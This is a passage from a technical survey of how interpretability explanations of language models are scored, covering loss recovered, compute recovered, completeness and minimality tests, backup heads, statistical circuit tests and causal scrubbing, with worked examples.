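The first two circuits were wrong every time, whereas random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the usual counterfactual replacement, circuits for this task in the same three models were at least 97% accurate. The circuit that withstood the change of ablation also kept the largest share of its model, which fits Senthil Kumar's observation that circuits from ordinary search methods do so mainly when they keep most of the graph. If so, the scores of the smallest circuits, which look best on a count of parts, depend most on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model.

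Some results hold up better. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the backup heads in GPT-2 small by ranking heads by how much more ablating them matters once the name movers are removed. It measured how often a known backup head ranks above another head, and repeated the test with four kinds of replacement value.

| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Random noise |
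|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 60% | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| Comparing effects with and without the name movers | 94% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The second ranking is stable, but doubling every effect would leave a ranking unchanged and might change a faithfulness percentage. Robustness tables like this one therefore don't resolve Miller and colleagues' objection to the percentages.

### Loss recovered

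People who train sparse autoencoders usually want to preserve a model's behaviour on text in general, not on a single task. They measure it by the loss, which is the average of −log(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A typical protocol, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), runs the model three times on the same text: once normally, once with the activations at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and once with those activations replaced by zeros. The score is

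loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(reconstruction)) / (L(zero) − L(model))

This is the faithfulness formula with the loss as its measure and zero ablation as its baseline. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros would score 0% and a perfect one 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. (Causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations by swapping activations, has its own loss-recovered formula.)

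Zeros make a very weak baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, its loss with the reconstruction is 3.7, and its loss with zeros is 10. The autoencoder recovers

(10 − 3.7) / (10 − 3.0) = 90%

A loss of 10 is close to what one would get by guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which is 10.8. Overwriting the whole residual stream at a layer wipes out nearly everything the model has computed about the text, and almost any reconstruction is better than that. With a more competent baseline whose loss is 5, the same autoencoder recovers only

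(5 − 3.7) / (5 − 3.0) = 65%

The extra loss is 0.7 in both calculations. This halves the geometric mean probability of the correct next token.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with 16 million features that they trained on one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

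*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and the 2026 protocol above still use the zero baseline. This does little harm when researchers compare autoencoders at the same layer of the same model, because the baseline is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. It becomes misleading when someone takes a score of 98% to mean that almost all of the model's behaviour was kept.

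Even a perfect score may come from a useless dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an imaginary autoencoder with infinitely many features, only one of them active at a time. If the features cover the space densely enough, there is one for every possible activation, and the reconstruction is exact. This explanation would cite a single part and preserve all of the behaviour, so it would score perfectly on both size and faithfulness, but it would only be a lookup table. *SAEBench* therefore treats the trade-off between the number of active features and reconstruction quality as a necessary but not sufficient test.

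### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao and colleagues proposed replacing the percentage of loss with a percentage of training compute. This means finding how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the explained model. Bushnaq and colleagues apply this to their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model by looking up the loss on the original model's training curve. If the original model reached that loss 27% of the way through training, the explanation recovers 27% of the pretraining compute.

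Their decomposition includes a network that estimates how important each parameter subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the loss with various subcomponents removed or scaled down. The table's last column applies the loss-recovered formula to these losses, with a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens (a loss of 10.83) as the baseline.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered from a uniform guess |
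|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The third row gives the figure of 27%, but it isn't a test in which everything unimportant is gone. Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, so the ones with no importance were on average still half present. The fourth row is closer to a faithfulness test. It keeps an average of 205 subcomponents at each position, out of about 10,000 in use, and removes the others completely. By this measure the explanation recovers 12% of the compute. (They also let an algorithm choose the most damaging removals, which is a harsher test again.)

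The two percentages differ so much because training has diminishing returns. A model's loss drops quickly at first and then very slowly, so most of the compute goes into the last small improvements. In the table, the first 0.01 of extra loss accounts for almost 18% of the compute, while the increase from 2.94 to 3.02 accounts for less than 4%. Compute recovered is therefore good at separating nearly perfect explanations, whose loss recovered scores all round up to 100%. However, in that range an error of 0.005 in the loss could change compute recovered by several points.

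Bushnaq and colleagues note that their 8 to 27% compares favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, especially as they decomposed every layer's weight matrices and Gao and colleagues replaced only one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency. For example, a model might reach a loss of 2.85 after one unit of compute, 2.75 after four and 2.71 after ten. An explanation with a loss of 2.85 then recovers 25% of the compute if training stops at four units but 10% if it continues to ten, although the explanation predicts text equally well in both cases. A small model trained for a long time can therefore look harder to explain than it is. GPT-4 and a 67-million-parameter model differ in so many ways that comparing 10% with 27% gives little evidence of which method is better.

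The restatement in terms of compute can also mislead because an explained model needn't behave like the earlier checkpoint whose loss it matches. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the explained model may have kept abilities that the checkpoint lacked and lost others that the checkpoint already had.

### Scoring the whole curve

All of these scores apply to one circuit at a time, and someone has to decide how large that circuit should be. Mueller and colleagues avoid the decision by testing circuits of many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, their two scores are

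CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the 100% line, and zero is best. They correspond to the two goals that Mueller and colleagues distinguish. A method whose circuits reach 120% gains on CPR and loses on CMD. In practice they measure f at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines.

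These scores depend relatively little on small circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, but they cover only a tenth of the range of k. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100%, where the curve is based on two measurements, and the one at 100% always equals 1 because the circuit there is the whole model. Suppose one method reaches 90% faithfulness with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%. If neither curve exceeds 90% before the 10% size and the two are the same from there on, their CPR scores can differ by at most 0.09. The scores therefore barely reflect a tenfold difference in circuit size, which would matter a great deal to anyone inspecting the circuits.

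Mueller and colleagues say nobody can predict the best or worst possible value of either score for a realistic network. The scores are meant for comparing search methods on the same model and task, and a CPR of 0.8 in one model can't be compared with 0.7 in another. They also trained a model to contain a specified circuit, so they could check directly which edges a method finds.

Elimadi's comparison of the two GPT-2 copies shows that summarising the curve by its area can leave out a lot. The ordinary copy has the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60, which suggests that its behaviour is easier to capture with few edges. Yet it needs four times as many edges as the adversarially trained copy to reach 90% faithfulness, and eight times as many to reach 95%. The areas seem to give a lot of weight to very small subgraphs, where the ordinary copy is more faithful. The adversarially trained copy passes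 95% with 6% of its edges, so its area on a linear scale of edge counts would be far above 0.60 unless the curve dropped again. Elimadi treats the area as a description of how well partial subgraphs perform, not as a measure of circuit size.

The advantage at high faithfulness also held for every adversarially trained copy that passed Elimadi's checks and for a pair trained on a different collection of text, with between two and eight times fewer edges. But the main pair's ranking is reversed at 70% faithfulness, so a claim that one model has a smaller circuit than another needs to state the faithfulness level.

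## Testing for parts left out and parts not needed

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still leave out half of the components that produce it. Suppose a model can compute an answer by either of two separate routes, A and B. An explanation that cites only A scores 100% on faithfulness, and so does one that cites A, B and a dozen idle components. Wang and colleagues encountered missing routes when the backup name movers in GPT-2 small took over from the name movers. They proposed a test for parts left out, called completeness, and a test for parts not needed, called minimality.

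### Doing the same damage to the circuit and the model

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the components in X run normally and the experimenter mean-ablates the rest. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is any subset of the circuit. The incompleteness score for K is

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. In the two-route example, suppose the circuit contains only A, and K is also A. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still has B and answers as before. The large difference between them shows that the circuit is missing a route.

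A 13-edge circuit is small enough to test every subset, but a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets (about 67 million), and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for damaging subsets in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and built subsets greedily, at each step drawing a few heads at random and adding the one that raised the score most.

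Random subsets and whole classes gave only small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) One of these subsets contained two name movers, two heads that help detect the repeated name, and a head that attends to the preceding word. The experimenters therefore knew that the circuit was missing something, but they did not know what, because such mixtures are hard to interpret.

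A more thorough search might find a subset with a higher score, so 3.09 is only a lower bound on how incomplete the circuit is. The greedy search, the harshest version of the test, found similarly high scores for the smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, so both circuits failed and the search didn't show which was better. The fuller circuit did do better than the smaller one when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads.

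### Whether each part matters somewhere

For minimality, each part v of the circuit has to make a difference after the removal of some set K of other parts:

minimality(v) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|, for the most favourable K

Without K, the test would reject both routes in the two-route example, since removing A changes nothing while B is present. Once B is gone, removing A destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a suitable K for each of their 26 heads. For example, three heads detect repeated words, and with two of them already removed, removing the third lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. The weakest cases were two backup heads, whose removal lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41. That drop is about 1% of the original logit difference, so whether these heads pass depends on how small an effect one counts.

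Completeness has to hold for every K, while minimality needs just one suitable K, so more searching can only make a circuit look less complete and more minimal. Neither result means much unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers searched.

Niels and Iván, participants in the 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme, found that the formulas can give the wrong result even when the search is unlimited. Their toy model adds the outputs of three parts. Part A does the task perfectly, and the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. Setting only one of these constants to zero makes the sum wrong, and performance drops from 1 to 0.

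| Circuit | Performance | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the whole model) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The circuit of A and +1 fails the completeness test even when K is empty, because the model scores 1 and the circuit scores 0. Adding −1 makes the circuit complete, as one would expect, but removing +1 does too.

According to the formulas, the whole model and A alone are both faithful, complete and minimal, though A has only a third of the parts. The whole model counts as minimal because removing any single part ruins it. The minimality test checks parts one at a time, so it doesn't detect that the two constants can be removed only together. Niels and Iván take this as a strong reason to compute the minimality score for every subset of parts, but that again requires testing exponentially many subsets.

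Whether the whole model counts as minimal also depends on how finely we divide it into components. If we merge the two constants into one component, the calculation stays the same, but removing that component changes nothing, so the model is no longer minimal.

This example depends on zero ablation. Mean ablation would avoid the problem because it would replace each constant with its average, which is the same constant. But two parts whose outputs vary from sentence to sentence and still cancel would cause the same problem under mean ablation. Oskin's finding that large positive and negative contributions to a logit mostly cancel suggests that this could happen in real models.

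### Three quantities called completeness

Many later papers use "completeness" for a much simpler test, in which the experimenter removes the circuit from the model and checks how much of the behaviour is left. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt this version because sampling too few subsets K can make the original score unreliable. They measure the distance between the outputs of the intact model and the model without the circuit, and a large distance is good. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a ratio instead:

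completeness = P(M without C) / P(M)

A small language model trained on children's stories was designed to have only eight neurons per layer active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only a circuit of 11 neurons active, that probability is about 0.93, and with only those neurons removed, it is about 0.20. Dividing each by 0.98 gives the circuit a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, where the ideal completeness is 0.

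The newer test is closely related to a single case of the original one. If K is the entire circuit, the incompleteness score is |F(nothing) − F(M without C)|, which is small only if the model without the circuit does about as badly as a fully ablated model. Faithfulness corresponds to the case where K is empty. A researcher who reports faithfulness and the newer test has therefore checked only these two extremes, not the subsets in between.

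A circuit can pass at both extremes and still leave out a part. For example, if a behaviour needs part A and either B1 or B2, a proposed circuit of A and B1 leaves out B2.

| What is running | Does the behaviour occur? |
|---|---|
| The circuit (A and B1) | Yes |
| The model without the circuit (B2) | No |
| The circuit without B1 (A) | No |
| The model without B1 (A and B2) | Yes |

The first two rows show perfect faithfulness and perfect completeness in the newer sense. The last two rows differ, so the circuit is incomplete in the original sense, and the missing part is B2. GPT-2 small's backup heads are much like B2, because they copy the name only if earlier heads have detected which name is repeated.

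In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a third meaning along with attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. The nodes of such a graph are the tokens of the prompt, the learned features that are active, the candidate outputs, and error nodes. An error node stands for whatever the dictionary of features failed to reproduce at that point. Each edge has a weight that shows how much one node contributes to another. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the two scores that come with these graphs, which one can write as

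completeness score = Σ I(t) × (1 − e(t)) / Σ I(t)

replacement score = T / (T + E)

In the first formula, I(t) is the influence of node t on the output, e(t) is the share of t's input that comes from error nodes, and the sums run over all nodes that receive input. In the second, T is the influence that reaches the output from the prompt's tokens through features, and E is the influence that starts at error nodes.

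Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second feature, which feeds the output, and at each of the three steps a fifth of the input comes from an error node. The completeness score is 80%, because four fifths of every node's input is explained. The replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%, because it counts only the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the token. A longer chain with the same share of error at each step would have a lower replacement score but the same completeness score.

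These scores are computed without ablation, so they measure what share of the influence in the graph passes through features, but not whether the model's behaviour would survive without everything else. They also don't penalise size, so a graph with thousands of features can score very well. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, therefore counts only the features that a user has kept and grouped. The paper's own method keeps the most influential features, up to 95% of the total influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700.

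The scores also depend on the prompt. In 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose with conversation length. It suggests, among other hypotheses, that the tokens account for a smaller share of the influence in long prompts, but it tests none of them. A higher score may therefore reflect a longer prompt rather than a better explanation. A score is easy to misread on its own, since a completeness of 0.2 is fairly good for Korznikov's circuit but would be very poor for an attribution graph.

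### Why testing one part at a time misses backups

Many methods for finding circuits remove one part at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so. When two parts form an OR gate, removing either alone has no effect, so these methods don't detect that removing both would stop the behaviour. Testing pairs would find this case, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. But the model has three name movers and eight backups, so testing pairs may not be enough, and there are 487,344 groups of three to test.

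One approach that takes less compute is to start with everything ablated and restore parts one at a time. If A and B form an OR gate, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so this procedure finds both. It fails for an AND gate, where restoring one part does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions and compare the results. They classify edges that only the removal search finds as parts of AND gates, and edges that only the restoration search finds as parts of OR gates. They assign edges that both searches find to ADDER gates, where the contributions add up.

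They checked the classification on the Mary-and-John task by removing one or two edges that lead into the same component. Removing one OR edge changed the output little. Removing two AND edges did little more damage than removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more. These results are what we would expect if the labels were correct. However, the classification is reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If one returns many more, some of its ADDER edges will be misclassified as AND or OR edges.

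Chen and colleagues also work out that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every OR edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Both need all the ADDER edges. Someone who minimises a circuit while checking only faithfulness will therefore tend to delete the backup OR edges that the completeness test is meant to detect.

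Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues published in July 2026, looks for backups by comparing two situations. The researcher supplies a set S of parts that are already known to matter, and gives every other head u the score

score(u) = (effect of removing u when S is gone) − (effect of removing u when S is present)

The effect is the average size of the change in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. An irrelevant head has no effect with or without S, whereas a backup starts to have one once S is removed. The paper includes a proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head on every measurement of that head in the intact model, so telling them apart requires a comparison of this kind.

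In GPT-2 small, S was the three name movers. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. The score therefore seems to identify backups for the name movers specifically, rather than any head that becomes more important after damage.

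They also tested whether the heads with the highest scores complete a circuit. They measured how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the model and in the circuit, then compared the two drops. Adding the top eight heads reduced the gap between the drops from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. But a simpler ranking, based only on each head's effect after the name movers were removed, gave the smallest gap, 0.18. Its heads matched the known backups less well, because removing them changed the model's predictions in a noticeably different way. A circuit can therefore get a better incompleteness score by including the wrong parts. The score also covers only one of the millions of subsets in the original test, the name movers.

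The evidence beyond this well-studied case is weaker. Across 12 further tests with several groups of heads, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much it repaired the damage was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed a circuit better than adding random ones. The method also requires the researcher to know the main parts first. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the researcher would have to find those parts with one of the methods that miss backups.

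### Testing circuits against chance

For all of these scores, the researcher has to decide what counts as small or large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it very unlikely.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%). Rejecting it means that the circuit and the model do not perform alike.
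- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains have no statistical relation to the scores of the intact model. Rejecting it means that some information about the task is left outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the experimenters add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges, and repeat this thousands of times. The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge of the real circuit has a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary.

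They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, whose algorithms are known, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
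| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low would fail, while one that is far too high on half of the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass. In both the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail because it means only that the data did not rule out the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

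The failures on minimality were substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, with little loss of faithfulness when they removed the least important edges first. Yet every head in the Mary-and-John circuit had passed the minimality test of Wang and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that a head can be necessary even if many of its edges are not. Another is that Shi and colleagues tested each edge with the rest of the circuit in place, so removing an edge that belongs to a backup has little effect. Some of the edges that failed may be unnecessary for reproducing the behaviour but necessary for a complete account of it.

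The circuits did much better against random ones. Those for the Mary-and-John task and for choosing a later year were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Comparing the damage from removing a circuit was less informative. Shi and colleagues found that removing the Mary-and-John circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they ablated with counterfactual inputs, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

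### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can outperform random ones and still explain little about the task, because it may consist of parts the model needs for everything. It may also be an average over prompts that the model handles in different ways. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models: the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

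As in their comparison of features and neurons, a prompt's circuit is its top 10% of units, and a task's circuit is the units shared by at least half of the prompts. They zero-ablated the task's circuit on 200 other prompts and computed

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

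specificity gap = drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits

The random units come from outside the circuit and match it in number and type, because removing a large part of any model does some damage.

| Units | Method for ranking units | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
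| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. Both kinds of circuit were usually necessary. The exceptions were both kinds for Boolean logic and the neuron circuit for indirect object identification, whose removal left accuracy unchanged. The main results also held with mean ablation.

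The large units overlap because most of the circuits share the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits have 17 components in common: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task is. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that one circuit has and another lacks. For the addition circuit, this reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five circuits, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, or more.

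They point out that this overlap isn't necessarily a fault in the circuits, since a model may well use general-purpose machinery for many tasks. But a list of that machinery doesn't explain what is particular to any one task. The low reuse of neurons may also be real. If the model uses different neurons for different sentences, no fixed list of neurons describes how it does the task. Learned features didn't solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

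The method of ranking units may have more effect than the task on which units a circuit contains. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no units in common and 1 means identical circuits. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Several circuits, several sizes

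When several circuits can produce the same behaviour, its explanation has no single size. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that small networks trained on Boolean tasks had significantly more of these alternative circuits when their hidden layer was wider. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit. These networks are tiny, but if the pattern holds in language models, larger ones will have more alternative explanations for the same behaviour. Oskin's searches also suggest that language models have such alternatives, since a fifth of the time two searches on the same prediction found sufficient sets with nothing in common.

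Suppose a network can produce a behaviour through either of two chains, one with 3 parts and one with 8. The chains share no parts, and each needs all of its parts to work.

| What we count | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that produces the behaviour | 3 |
| The other circuit that produces it with no part to spare | 8 |
| Everything that can carry the behaviour | 11 |
| The fewest parts whose removal stops the behaviour | 2 |
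| Parts that every sufficient circuit contains | 0 |

All five numbers are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The smallest circuit is enough to show one way the model can produce the behaviour. Completeness in the original sense requires all 11 parts. An auditor who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to remove only two parts, one from each chain, but has to know about both chains to choose which two.

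## Causal scrubbing: testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

The tests so far check which parts an explanation cites, but not whether it describes them correctly. Wang and colleagues reported that three of their 26 heads detect repeated words. If they had said that those three heads count commas, the circuit would still have scored 87%. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a method that tests the choice of parts and their descriptions together. They developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

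### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping. The first graph is the model's computation, which the researcher may rewrite in any way that preserves its output on every input. The second graph, the interpretation, is a simpler calculation in terms people understand. The mapping pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the model, and any unpaired model node counts as irrelevant.

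This pairing implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If all that matters about a component is whether the input has some property, then swapping its activations on two inputs that share the property should do no harm. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps wherever the hypothesis allows them, all in the same run of the model:

1. Draw a reference input at random. The model will have to give the right answer for this input.
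2. Start at the output. Draw a new input on which the interpretation's output node has the same value as on the reference.
3. Move back to the components that feed into the output. For each one that the hypothesis cites, draw another input, which has to match the input from the previous step on that component's node in the interpretation.
4. For the components that the hypothesis leaves out, use their activations on an unrelated random input.
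5. Continue back to the start of the model, run it with all these replacements, and record the loss. Average over many reference inputs.

(In step 4, all the left-out components that feed into the same node share one random input. Otherwise the result would depend on whether someone had drawn an attention layer as one node or as eight heads.)

Suppose a toy model takes the rolls of two dice and answers "yes" if both are above 3. Component A outputs whether the first die is above 3, B does the same for the second die, and C answers "yes" if both A and B are positive. The dataset is all 36 possible rolls. If the hypothesis describes all three components correctly, one run might go like this:

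| Draw | Roll | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | (5, 2) | Nothing; the right answer is "no" |
| For C | (1, 6) | The reference's answer, "no" |
| For A | (3, 5) | (1, 6) in having a low first die |
| For B | (6, 4) | (1, 6) in having a high second die |

A receives a 3 and is negative, B receives a 4 and is positive, and C outputs "no". This is correct for the reference roll, even though A would have been positive and B negative on that roll. The scrubbed model's output is correct for every reference roll and every set of draws.

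### The score

Chan and colleagues compare the scrubbed model's loss with the intact model's loss and with the loss after shuffling the correct answers at random among the inputs.

loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

In the toy model, we can use the share of wrong answers as the loss. The model says "yes" a quarter of the time and "yes" is right a quarter of the time, so with shuffled answers it is wrong in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5% of cases. Here is how three hypotheses about A score if B is described correctly:

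| Hypothesis about A | Wrong answers | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| It checks whether the first die is above 3 | 0% | 100% |
| It checks whether the first die is even | 25.9% | 31% |
| It doesn't matter | 25.0% | 33% |

Under the second hypothesis, a 2 may replace a 4 because both are even, and this changes A's output. Ablating everything outside the circuit can't detect the mistake, because the circuit of A, B and C is the whole model and its faithfulness is 100% no matter how we describe A. Testing the third hypothesis amounts to ordinary resampling ablation of A, a special case of causal scrubbing.

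The shuffled-answer baseline has a higher loss than a guesser who knows only how common each answer is. Chan and colleagues chose it because they want to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea why could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and this hypothesis scores exactly 0%. Chan and colleagues add that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

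In causal scrubbing, a component "doesn't matter" if its activations carry no task-relevant information about the current input, though later components may still rely on those activations having their usual range and spread. The method therefore resamples the activations from other inputs, which keeps the spread. Replacing them with zero or an average removes it and may also put the model in a state that never normally occurs, with unpredictable effects.

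They illustrate the problem with a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to switch to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Some training methods encourage such backups by zeroing modules at random. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation triggers the switch to M3, and M2 looks irrelevant. With resampling, the model keeps using M2, whose output is now wrong, so performance drops.

### Balanced parentheses

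Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that they had already studied by other means. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Their earlier work suggested that the outputs of two heads indicate whether a string passes the first check, and the output of a third head indicates whether it passes the second. They tested increasingly detailed versions of this hypothesis on randomly generated strings.

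| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, but for the third head instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
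| All of these details together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The method was useful for comparing hypotheses, and it confirmed that the two heads also look at the first parenthesis. But Chan and colleagues note that they could not have known from the first score of 88% that something was missing. The count of parentheses is so closely related to what the heads compute that a slightly wrong description still scores well.

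The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because each added detail allows more swaps. The last hypothesis uses up to 51 different inputs in a single run. It combines two other hypotheses, and its loss is about the sum of theirs, so small errors in each part add up.

A score of 72% sounds respectable, but a loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a model that ignores the string. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and someone who always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

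−(0.26 × log 0.26 + 0.74 × log 0.74) = 0.573

On the loss-recovered scale, this constant guess would score 87%, higher than the last two hypotheses. It scores so high because the baseline loss, measured with the answers shuffled, is 4.30. The intact model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer for every string, and after shuffling that answer is wrong for 39% of the strings, which makes the loss large.

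One author later conceded that the table should have included the constant guess, but argued that the result was still meaningful. Resampling leaves the model as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The author thought that making the model's outputs less confident would probably bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, but didn't measure this. The accuracy gives the prediction some support, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. The explanation therefore does capture something about how the model tells the strings apart, but we can't infer this from the 72%.

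### Induction

The second test used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Some heads in its second layer are induction heads, which continue text that has appeared before. If "Dursley" occurs early in a passage and "Durs" appears again later, these heads attend to the token that followed the first "Durs" and predict "ley".

According to the standard account, a first-layer head copies information about the previous token to each position. The induction head's key comes from this information, while its query and value come directly from the token embeddings. Chan and colleagues tested the claims about the key, query and value separately and then together, on text where induction tends to help.

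| Claim tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Where the value comes from | 90% |
| Where the key comes from | 79% |
| Where the query comes from | 51% |
| All three | 35% |

These percentages use a different baseline. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on another passage. The percentages are shares of this 0.053 increase, so the 35% here and the 72% for parentheses are not on the same scale.

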